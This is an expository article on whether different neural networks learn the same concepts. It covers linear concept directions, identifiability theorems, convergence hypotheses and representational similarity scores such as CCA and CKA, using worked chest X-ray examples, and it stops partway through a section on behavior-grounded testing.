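# Do Different AI Models Learn the Same Concepts? Measures, Evidence and Clinical Consequences

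## What it means for two models to share a concept

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the network's design and the example data, and a training procedure uses that data to set the weights. Two networks that separate teams trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays can be equally accurate even if their weights have no visible similarity. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have asked whether such networks nevertheless encode the same properties of their inputs, or "concepts". They have studied image models, language models and, more recently, models on which hospitals may build diagnostic tools. They disagree about the answer partly because the word "share" covers at least three different claims.

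### From an input to a point

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. For an image, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels. For text, the network looks up a stored list for each word or word fragment. The list a layer computes for an input is that input's *representation*, or embedding, at that layer.

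Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 1,024 numbers, a common length in image models, fixes a point in a 1,024-dimensional space. Distances and angles work there as usual. The *representation space*, or latent space, is the space in which one layer of a model places all its inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) writes these positions as a matrix with one row per input and one column per number in the list.

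A layer often produces several lists for one input, one for each region of an image or each word of a sentence, and researchers must decide how to reduce them to one. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) compared 46 image models. For some, it averaged the lists across regions. For others, it used the list at an extra position, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. "The representation of this image" therefore always means the representation taken from a particular layer by a particular method.

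Models tend to place similar inputs close together. For example, a language model places "dog" near "pet", "bark" and "furry", and far from "molasses" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

### Concepts as directions

In this field, a *concept* is a property of the input that a person can name and that a model's representation tracks. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes a concept as a factor that can be changed in isolation, for example by translating a sentence from English to French without changing its meaning.

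Researchers often model a concept as a direction in the representation space. The idea owes much to an old finding about word representations:

representation("king") − representation("queen") ≈ representation("man") − representation("woman")

If the difference between the female and male representations is roughly the same vector for every matched pair, that vector can represent the concept. Park and colleagues distinguish three senses of "direction". It can mean the line along which the differences between matched pairs all lie, or the direction found by a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the coordinates that a researcher fits to predict the property. It can also mean a vector that, when added to a representation, changes the property in the model's output and leaves other properties alone. They prove connections between these senses, though only for the last layer of a language model,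 as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

Treating concepts as directions is only an approximation, and it fits some concepts better than others. Language models place the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral, so networks do not represent all concepts as directions. The weaker claim that they represent some concepts this way is safe, but almost nothing could refute it. How well a probe detects a concept also depends on how a person names the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones in its representations were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

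A single model can also hold several versions of one concept. Sonthalia and colleagues took pictures of two things and of three things, matched each "two" with a nearby "three", and checked whether the steps between the model's representations of them pointed the same way more than random steps did. They did this separately for dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within one kind of picture, the steps lined up in every model. Across kinds, such as when the direction from fingers was tested on digits, they lined up in only 46.9% of cases. The researchers measured the fit by average cosine, which is 1 for directions that match and 0 for unrelated ones. In SigLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the direction from dots fitted spheres almost as well as it fitted other dots, with cosines of 0.54 and 0.68. In a model trained on category labels, the same two figures were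 0.05 and 0.50. The label-trained model has one concept of three for dots and another for spheres, so whether another model shares its concept of three has no single answer.

### What can differ between two models

A network's *architecture* is its design, as distinct from its training. For example, a convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a transformer cuts the input into pieces and computes how much each piece should draw on each of the others. The *seed* is the random starting choice of a training run, and two models may differ only in their seed.

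The *pretraining objective* is what a model is trained to do before anyone puts it to use. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained 101 medical imaging models, and their set-ups give concrete versions of the main types:

- Label supervision trains the network to predict labels, such as 13 findings on a chest X-ray.
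- Self-distillation trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a moving average of the student's own.
- Masked reconstruction blanks out part of the image, 75% of the patches in this study, and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels.
- Contrastive learning pulls together the representations of things that belong together, such as two altered copies of one image or an X-ray and its written report, and pushes the rest apart.

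Most language models have a simpler objective, which is to predict the next word.

### Why coordinates do not compare

Suppose two models each turn an X-ray into just two numbers. Model B is model A turned by 90 degrees.

| Image | Disease? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | yes | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | no | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| 4 | no | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

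The rule "disease if the first coordinate is above zero" is right on all four images in model A. In model B it is right only on images 2 and 3, which is no better than chance. But B has lost no information. Image 1 is 2 units from image 2 and 4 units from image 3 in both models, and the rule "disease if the second coordinate is above zero" is right on all four images in B. The rule has to rotate with the space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general form. If an invertible matrix M moves every point h to Mh, a probe's weights w must become (Mᵀ)⁻¹w for its readings to stay the same.

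The representations in a real language model can also change without changing its output. A typical language model computes the probability of the next word from the product λ·γ, where λ represents the text so far and γ is a list of numbers for the candidate word. Park and colleagues observe that multiplying every γ by any invertible matrix, and every λ by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same for both versions.

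That freedom includes stretching as well as turning, and stretching, unlike turning, can change an image's nearest neighbor. If we multiply the second coordinate in model A by five, the images sit at (2, 5), (2, −5), (−2, 5) and (−2, −5). The rule on the first coordinate is still right on all four, but the nearest neighbor of image 1 changes from image 2, which also shows the disease, to image 3, which does not.

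Whether the stretched model counts as "the same" as the original depends partly on which differences we choose to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute about this. Some researchers want to ignore every invertible linear change, because the next layer could undo it. Others object that training does not treat all such versions alike, and that nearly any two representations would be equivalent under this rule when there are more coordinates than inputs. Yao and colleagues want researchers to state, with every claim about a representation, which changes count as mere redescription. At minimum, they say, a quantity does not describe the model if it can change when the weights are altered in a way that leaves the model computing exactly the same function.

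### Three claims in one phrase

A claim that two models share a concept may mean that both place the same inputs near to and far from each other. Researchers test this with similarity scores. They run one set of inputs through both models, work out the pattern of distances or neighbors inside each, and compare the patterns. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". The approach avoids the rotation problem because rotating a space doesn't change its distances. However, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) warns that different scores often give conflicting results. The scores also describe all inputs at once and don't identify any particular concept. Two X-ray models may agree because both sort images by hospital or camera angle,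 and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that agreement between models on chest X-rays depended more on such factors than on the clinical findings.

A different claim, about readout, is that the same property can be recovered from both models. The evidence is a probe that succeeds on each model or, better, a probe fitted on one that still works on the other after a linear map translates between their spaces. Readout can match even when arrangement does not, as with the stretched model above. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report a real case in which two public models shared, on average, fewer than one of an X-ray's ten nearest neighbors. Yet classifiers for 14 findings kept 98.7% of their original AUROC when transferred between the models through a linear map. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

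Probes also pick up whatever correlates with the property they are meant to detect. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts in a collection are mostly about men, a probe for gender may partly detect French. Success on one property is also weak evidence about any other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) formalizes this point. If two representations agree on everything needed to reconstruct the input, they agree on every task that derives from it, but two models that agree on a single task may each have discarded different details.

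The strongest claim is that both models use the property in the same way to produce their outputs. A probe cannot establish this, because it shows that information is present in a representation but not that later layers use it. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers fitted probes for word classes, sentence length and many other properties, building what Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a rich catalogue of information present in networks. To find out whether a model uses that information, researchers have to delete or overwrite part of a representation and observe the effect on the output.

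A model may not use a concept that a probe can read from it, and it may use one that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately at the positions of the objects, but overwriting those positions did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count at the same positions, yet overwriting them changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a related experiment that split representations into many small components. Removing components that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output far more often than removing an equal number that only the probe relied on. Two X-ray models might therefore share the concept of a chest tube in the sense that a probe can read it from both, even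 though only one uses it to diagnose a collapsed lung.

Two models can give the same answers and still represent their inputs differently. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to solve on paper. The network computes y = W₂W₁x, and its internal representation of the input x is W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the representation to QW₁x and leaves the output the same. If the network has enough spare hidden units, the representation can vary even more. In one example, the network perfectly solves a task that sorts items into a hierarchy, while its internal representations, plotted as points, trace the outline of an elephant. Two networks can also share the same internal representations and produce different outputs, because W₂ can differ.

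This result shows which solutions exist, but training may rarely produce such arbitrary representations in practice. When Braun and colleagues required the network to tolerate noise in its weights, most of the freedom to vary the representations disappeared, and they had to reflect the task. Still, equal accuracy on its own is weak evidence for any of the three claims.

### Why anyone asks

Some of the interest is scientific. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, for instance, holds that models converge on one representation of the world as they grow and see more data. Shared concepts also have practical uses outside medicine. According to *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, researchers at Imperial College London mapped seven leading models of atomic interactions into a common space to compare the models directly and join parts of their representations.

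Establishing which direction in a model stands for which concept takes a lot of work, and the model may be obsolete soon afterwards. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers gather evidence. A finding about one language model may not hold for another with different training data or a different architecture. If a new model shared the old one's concepts, researchers could reuse the existing explanation and check it instead of starting again.

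In medicine, the question matters because models get replaced. Developers increasingly start from a *foundation model*, a large network trained once on broad data, and fit small diagnostic classifiers on its representations. The 18 public models that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared appeared between 2020 and 2026. A hospital that swaps the model underneath a classifier is like someone who moves from model A to model B and keeps the rule about the first coordinate. Unless the classifier can be transferred, someone has to collect new labels, refit it and validate it again. US Food and Drug Administration guidance on "predetermined change control plans" lets a manufacturer specify such a replacement, and the protocol for validating it, in advance.

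The kind of sharing that matters depends on what the hospital has built. A tool that searches an archive for similar past cases returns nearest neighbors, so the new model must arrange images as the old one did. For a classifier, readout and a good linear map are enough. If doctors trusted the old system because someone had shown why it flagged a patient, that explanation applies to the new model only if the new model uses the same property in the same way.

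## What theory says about when trained models must agree

One of these kinds of sharing, readout through a linear map, is mathematically guaranteed, but only for models that make exactly the same predictions, which separately trained models almost never do. Later work examines how much of the guarantee still holds when the predictions are close but not identical, and whether something in training makes models more similar anyway.

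### Models with identical predictions

The guarantee comes from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. They consider models that turn an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and keep another list of M numbers, g(y), for every possible answer y. The probability of an answer is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Language models such as GPT-2 typically have this form, with the text so far as x and the next word as y. So do many image classifiers, in which f(x) is the last representation before the output and g(y) holds the weights for class y.

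Suppose a second model, with lists f′ and g′ of the same length, gives every answer the same probability as the first on every input. Take two answers, a and b, and divide their probabilities. The sum is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

exp(f(x)·g(a)) / exp(f(x)·g(b)) = exp(f′(x)·g′(a)) / exp(f′(x)·g′(b))

Taking logarithms gives

f(x)·[g(a) − g(b)] = f′(x)·[g′(a) − g′(b)]

Both sides are the log odds of a against b. This is one equation about M numbers, so we need M of them. Choose M pairs of answers and make the differences g(a) − g(b) the columns of a matrix L, and the differences g′(a) − g′(b) the columns of L′. Then

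Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

and if both matrices are invertible,

f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The matrix A depends only on the answer vectors, so the same A works for every input. Both representations are linear re-encodings of the same M log odds.

The matrices are invertible only if the answers are varied enough, which requires at least M + 1 answers for a representation of M numbers. GPT-2 easily has enough, since it chooses among about 50,000 word fragments and its representations are far shorter than that. A classifier that sorts tissue samples into nine classes, like some of those that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained, would have enough only if its representation had at most eight numbers. The representations of the public medical models in their study have between 512 and 1,536. When there are too few answers, identical predictions fix the representation only along the directions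 in which the answer vectors differ, and the rest of the representation can vary. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the low agreement they found under label supervision, but they did not test it in their trained models.

A model's outputs stay the same if we multiply f by any invertible matrix and adjust g to compensate. The theorem adds that, given enough variety among the answers, no other change preserves the outputs. It therefore guarantees that when two models have the same outputs, a linear probe fitted on one has an exact counterpart on the other. The models may still differ in their axes, distances and neighbors, because the map between them can rotate or stretch the space, as in the example of X-rays reduced to two numbers.

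The theorem also covers only the last representation before the output. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent result for earlier layers as an open problem. Whether two models compute their answers by the same steps is a separate question. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) approaches it by comparing the representations of many altered versions of each model.

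### Nearly identical predictions

One might expect models with almost the same predictions to have almost linearly related representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this is false if "almost the same" means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, this is

Σ p(y | x) log[p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

and researchers average it over inputs. Standard training of such models minimizes a loss that differs from a KL divergence only by a constant.

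KL divergence weights each answer by its probability, while the representation depends on the log odds of all the answers, including the very unlikely ones. Suppose two models are equally sure that a photo shows a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "truck" one in a billion, and the other does the reverse. Their log odds for dog against truck are +6.9 and −6.9. This large disagreement adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence.

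Nielsen and colleagues construct an example of this. In two dimensions, the answer vectors are arranged like the spokes of a wheel, with the inputs for each answer clustered around its spoke. A second model assigns the answers to the spokes in a different order, and each answer's cluster moves with it. Under some reorderings, no matrix maps one set of clusters onto the other. Lengthening the spokes without moving the clusters makes both models nearly certain of the same answers, so the KL divergence shrinks toward zero, but the representations stay as different as before. When the researchers lengthened the vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

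They saw something similar in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photos in ten categories. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one classifier, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between the representations was 0.55. This illustrates the mechanism but is weaker evidence than the construction, because the KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close to identical. The researchers had also restricted the representations to two numbers, which leaves little room for ten clusters.

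The link between similar outputs and similar representations can be restored by measuring closeness in a way that gives unlikely answers more weight. Nielsen and colleagues first proposed a measure based on how much the differences between the models' rescaled log probabilities vary. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 1,024 dimensions, the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0005. The CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to be useful.

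A simpler measure appears in the follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. A logit is the score f(x)·g(y) before the model converts it to a probability. The logit distance d is the square root of the average squared difference between two models' lists of logits, once each list is centered on zero. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

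where μ is the variance of the logits along whichever of their M main directions varies least. If part of the representation hardly affects the predictions, μ is small and the guarantee is weak.

A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance d if no answer's probability falls below some floor τ. But the bound on d² is 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible words, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the bound is at least 23 million times the KL divergence.

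This matters for distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to match the predictions of a "teacher". Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic bird images so that linear probes could read both the bird's class and an attribute such as crest color. Students trained to minimize KL divergence classified the birds about as well as their teachers, but probes on those students recovered the attribute barely more often than chance, which was 1 in 33. Probes on students trained to match the teacher's logits did far better, coming within 17 percentage points of the teacher for one version of the loss. The logit-trained students also had the smaller KL divergence on this dataset, so part of their advantage may be that they learned the teacher's predictions better.

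### The argument for convergence

None of these theorems covers models trained for different tasks, because such models don't have the same list of answers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) still expect them to converge, and offer three hypotheses, without proof, to explain why. First, each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer can serve many tasks than a few. Second, larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend to fit data in simple ways, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this bias grows with size, which would keep large models from using their spare capacity on peculiar solutions.

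Adding tasks cannot by itself make models share the same neighbors. If a model solves every task through a final linear layer, any invertible linear change to its representation leaves it just as able to solve them. More tasks can rule out a representation that lacks some information, but not a stretched version of one that has it. The argument from size rests on the assumption that different training objectives share a best representation. A small experiment by Nielsen and colleagues is consistent with that argument, but in the easier case where all the networks have the same task. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, and the wider networks were more similar in both their predictions and their representations.

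For one idealized case, Huh and colleagues work out what the common endpoint would be. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each sensor, such as a camera or a written description, gives every event its own distinct observation. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and has to decide whether they occurred close together in time or were drawn independently. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of the best possible answer are

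log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. If two events each have probability 0.01 and occur together with probability 0.005, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is about 3.9. For unrelated events it is 0. If the learner computes its log odds as a dot product, then perfect training gives

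f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

provided that the world is "smooth" enough for such an f to exist. Changing the sensor only relabels the events and doesn't alter how often they occur together. A model that sees only pictures and one that reads only text would therefore end up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant c.

That would be much stronger agreement than linear identifiability provides. In the earlier models, f and g could change in opposite ways and leave their product unchanged. Here both sides of the product come from f, so the only linear changes that preserve every product are rotations and reflections, which also preserve distances and neighbors.

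*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. This is a fair objection to the hypothesis in its general form. The derivation does supply a definite target, the table of PMI values, but only for contrastive learners of this type, and Huh and colleagues themselves call it one candidate. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on the endpoint. The evidence is also weaker than the claim. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange criteria for agreement in a lattice, with the claimed convergence at the top and neighbor overlap, the evidence offered for it, near the bottom. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines that evidence.

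### A proof for linear networks

Near-perfect agreement can also come from the training procedure. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves this for networks simple enough to solve on paper. Each network is a chain of trainable matrices with no nonlinear steps. The chain sits between two fixed invertible matrices that stand in for the rest of a larger model. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, and may receive the same inputs in different linear encodings, which stand in for different sensors. Both learn the same target, a linear function of the input plus random noise. At the solution that training favors, every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and overall scale.

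Fitting the data isn't enough to produce this agreement, because the internal representation can change while the output stays the same, as in the two-layer example of Braun and colleagues. Almost all of the solutions with the lowest possible loss are therefore misaligned. Ziyin and Chuang trace the agreement to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each computed from a few random examples. To a first approximation, these finite, noisy steps have the same effect as adding a penalty on the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss on each example changes with the weights.

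A network with two weights shows how the penalty selects among solutions that fit the data equally well. Suppose the output is w₂w₁x and fitting the data requires w₂w₁ = 6. The pairs (1, 6) and (2, 3) both fit. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂². That sum is 37 for the first pair and 13 for the second, and its minimum for positive weights is 12, when both equal √6. With matrices, similar balancing leaves only a rotation undetermined, and the solution does not depend on the fixed matrices or input encodings.

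Ziyin and Chuang note that none of the three reasons Huh and colleagues give applies here. There is only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so no solution computes a simpler function than another.

### How far real training meets the conditions

Their proof fails under several ordinary conditions, including weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. In the linear networks, training with weight decay and without the gradient penalty leaves traces of each network's input encoding in every layer but the last, which counts against convergence. Huh and colleagues, however, expect simplicity to drive convergence, and they list weight decay as one source of that simplicity. Neither argument establishes the effect of weight decay in large nonlinear models.

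Agreement also fails when the steps are infinitely small, because the gradient penalty vanishes and the final representation then depends on the starting weights, which differ between seeds. With steps of ordinary size, training can become unstable before it reaches the shared solution if the loss rises very steeply around it. A network may also stall at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum. Finally, the proof assumes that the errors left after training are pure noise, unrelated to the input, whereas real models make larger errors on some inputs than others.

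With finite data, two models may agree on common inputs and differ on rare ones. The identifiability theorem then guarantees a linear map between their representations only where their predictions match. If two X-ray models agree on ordinary pneumonia but not on an unusual infection, the theorem does not establish how their representations of that infection relate. Roeder and colleagues present their result as holding in the limit of unlimited data and complete training. In their experiments, representations came closer to being linearly related with more data, larger networks and further training.

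Theory gives less reason to expect agreement when models are trained on different tasks. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to models trained to do many things well, and accept that a special-purpose model might rely on shortcuts that no other model shares. A classifier trained on a handful of diagnoses is closer to a special-purpose model. In the linear networks, even re-encoding the labels changes the shared representation, although re-encoding the inputs does not. Ziyin and Chuang describe this as a prediction that no experiment has yet confirmed.

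Different modalities rarely carry the same information. The PMI argument requires each observation to identify its event completely, and the linear proof requires the two encodings to be invertible versions of the same input. A radiology report satisfies neither condition, because it leaves out most of what is in the image. In the linear model, features that appear in only one network's data generally prevent perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues suggest that alignment in such cases is limited by the information the inputs share and by each model's capacity, but they offer this as a starting point for a revised hypothesis, without deriving it.

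## Scores that compare whole representation spaces, and how they were tested

Theory guarantees agreement only under conditions that real training rarely meets, so researchers have to measure how similar two trained models are, often with a score that reduces the comparison to a single number. Let X be the matrix of the first model's representations of n inputs, with one row per input, and let Y be the corresponding matrix for the second model. Most scores assume centered data, so we subtract each column's mean from its entries.

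A score ignores a change to a representation if the change never alters the score's value. Klabunde and colleagues list the changes that researchers usually want a score to ignore: reordering the coordinates, rotating or reflecting the space, scaling the whole space by one factor, shifting every point by the same vector, and multiplying every point by the same invertible matrix. Ignoring more changes isn't always better, because even a rotation matters if the individual coordinates have meanings, as in some word representations whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark".

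### One example, several scores

In the earlier example of four X-rays, suppose the first coordinate tracks disease and the second tracks whether the image shows a chest tube. Model C represents the same two properties as model A but reverses their relative weights.

| Image | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| 4 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

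*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continues until one model has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. Model A's disease coordinate is always twice model C's, so their correlation is 1. The tube coordinates also have a correlation of 1, so the CCA score is 1.

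CCA gives a direction with hardly any variation as much weight as the main one, although weak directions may be mostly noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore discards the weakest *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance among the points each accounts for, before it computes the correlations. The disease direction accounts for 80% of the variance in model A, and the tube direction accounts for 80% in model C. If we keep enough components to cover 99% of the variance, SVCCA is 1 because both directions remain in both models. SVCCA drops to 0 if we keep only enough to cover 75%, because only the disease direction remains in model A and only the tube direction in model C.

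Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that contribute more to the first model's representation. Both correlations are 1 here, so PWCCA is 1 whatever the weights. However, the weights depend on the individual coordinates, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) reports that rotating the space can change PWCCA.

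The *Procrustes* method rotates or reflects one set of points to bring it as close as possible to the other. The smallest achievable sum of squared distances is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and ‖·‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values. If we first scale both matrices to norm 1, this distance runs from 0 to 2, and the corresponding similarity is

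‖XᵀY‖\* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

In the example, XᵀY has 8 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values sum to 16. Each model's squared norm is 20. The similarity is 16/20 = 0.8, and the distance is 0.4.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a standard method in neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each model, then correlates the two models' lists of distances.

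| Pairs of images | Distance in A | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is 0.5, but the ordinary correlation of the same distances is −0.16. "RSA" without further detail can therefore refer to more than one score.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, starts from similarities instead of distances. In its linear form, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their representations. That gives an n-by-n table for each model, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers, and it simplifies to

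linear CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator is 8² + 8² = 128. XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and YᵀY has 4 and 16, so each norm is √272. Linear CKA is 128/272 = 0.47.

CKA is lower than the Procrustes similarity because it squares the strength of each direction. The strengths are 2 and 1 in model A and 1 and 2 in model C. The Procrustes similarity is (2×1 + 1×2)/(4 + 1) = 0.8, while CKA is (4×1 + 1×4)/(16 + 1) = 0.47.

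Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity, most often exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs. Researchers set σ to some fraction of the median distance. In the example, kernel CKA is 0.48 when σ equals the median and 0.997 when σ is a fifth of the median. The second score is so high because, with the smaller σ, each image is similar only to itself in both models.

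*Neighbor overlap* is the share of an input's k nearest neighbors that two models have in common, averaged over inputs. The nearest neighbor of image 1 is image 2 in model A and image 3 in model C. The nearest neighbor of every other image also differs between the two models, so the overlap at k = 1 is 0. At k = 2 it is 1, because each image then has the same two neighbors in both models, such as images 2 and 3 for image 1. Jaccard similarity, a related score, divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct inputs in the two lists combined. Two lists of ten that share five have an overlap of 0.5 and a Jaccard similarity of 5/15.

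| Score | A against C | Changes it ignores, apart from shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | any invertible linear change |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.8 | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| RSA, rank correlation | 0.5 | any change that preserves the order of the distances |
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| Overlap of the nearest neighbor | 0 | any change that preserves every nearest neighbor |

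All these scores correctly describe the same two models, but each defines "similar" differently. The CCA of 1 is relevant to a hospital that wants to transfer a linear classifier from A to C, while the overlap of 0 is relevant to one that retrieves the most similar past case.

### When there are too few inputs

A score can also be high because the comparison used too few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that scores that ignore every invertible linear change, such as CCA, give all representations the same value once the representations have at least as many independent coordinates as there are inputs. With 1,000 X-rays and representations of 1,024 numbers, CCA would give a perfect score even when comparing a trained model with random numbers.

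The problem begins before that limit. If both models output independent noise with 512 coordinates, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is 512/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. That is 0.51 with 1,000 inputs and 0.10 with 5,000.

Linear CKA has a similar bias. For unrelated noise, its expected value is about

d / (n + d)

where d is the effective number of dimensions. To find d, we add up the variances along the principal components, square the total, and divide by the sum of the squared variances. If 512 coordinates vary equally and independently, d is 512, and CKA is about 0.34 with 1,000 inputs and 0.09 with 5,000. Trained models usually vary mostly along a few directions, which makes d smaller and the bias milder.

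The bias arises because every input is highly similar to itself, so the diagonals of the two tables match even if nothing else does. Kornblith and colleagues mention an unbiased estimator, published by Song and colleagues in 2007, for the quantity in CKA's numerator and denominator. The estimator sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the remaining sums. If we treat the four X-rays as a sample and apply this estimator throughout, CKA between A and C falls from 0.47 to −0.04. Nearly all of the original score came from each image's similarity to itself. Four images is an extreme case, and the correction shrinks as n grows relative to d.

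Two unrelated models have an average neighbor overlap of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors compared and n is the number of inputs. For ten neighbors among 1,000 inputs, this is about 1%, so an overlap of 0.2 is small on the scale from 0 to 1 but about 20 times the level expected by chance. The width and depth of the models can also inflate scores, which matters most in surveys of public models.

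### Matching layers across seeds

To find out which score is best, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They reasoned that a layer should be more similar to its counterpart in another network than to any other layer there. For each score, they counted how often the counterpart had the highest similarity. Guessing would succeed roughly 10% of the time.

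Linear CKA identified the counterpart in 99.3% of cases. Kernel CKA did equally well with a wide kernel but reached only 80.6% when σ was a fifth of the median distance. A score based on predicting one layer from another by linear regression reached 45.4%. SVCCA reached at most 15.1%, PWCCA 11.1%, and plain CCA between 1.4% and 10.6%, depending on whether the researchers averaged the correlations or their squares.

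This result helped make CKA the standard choice, although the gap was specific to that kind of network. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every score matched layers with reasonable accuracy, and a version of CCA was among the best.

CKA also helped the researchers find a fault in a network that they had made eight times deeper by repeating its layers. By this measure, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Classifiers fitted to each layer in turn stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which independently confirmed that the later layers added little.

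The match between layers calls for caution because, in the last layer before the output, two networks agreed along only about ten directions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Those directions had the most variance, and linear CKA gives them nearly all the weight.

### Changes that affect behavior

The layer test relies on the intuition that changing the seed makes no important difference. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used measured behavior instead. They argue that a good score should respond to changes that affect what a model can do and otherwise stay steady.

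The researchers started with BERT, a language model that turns sentences into representations, and deleted the principal components of its last layer, starting with the weakest. After each deletion, they fitted a linear probe to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change in a score as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models with different seeds.

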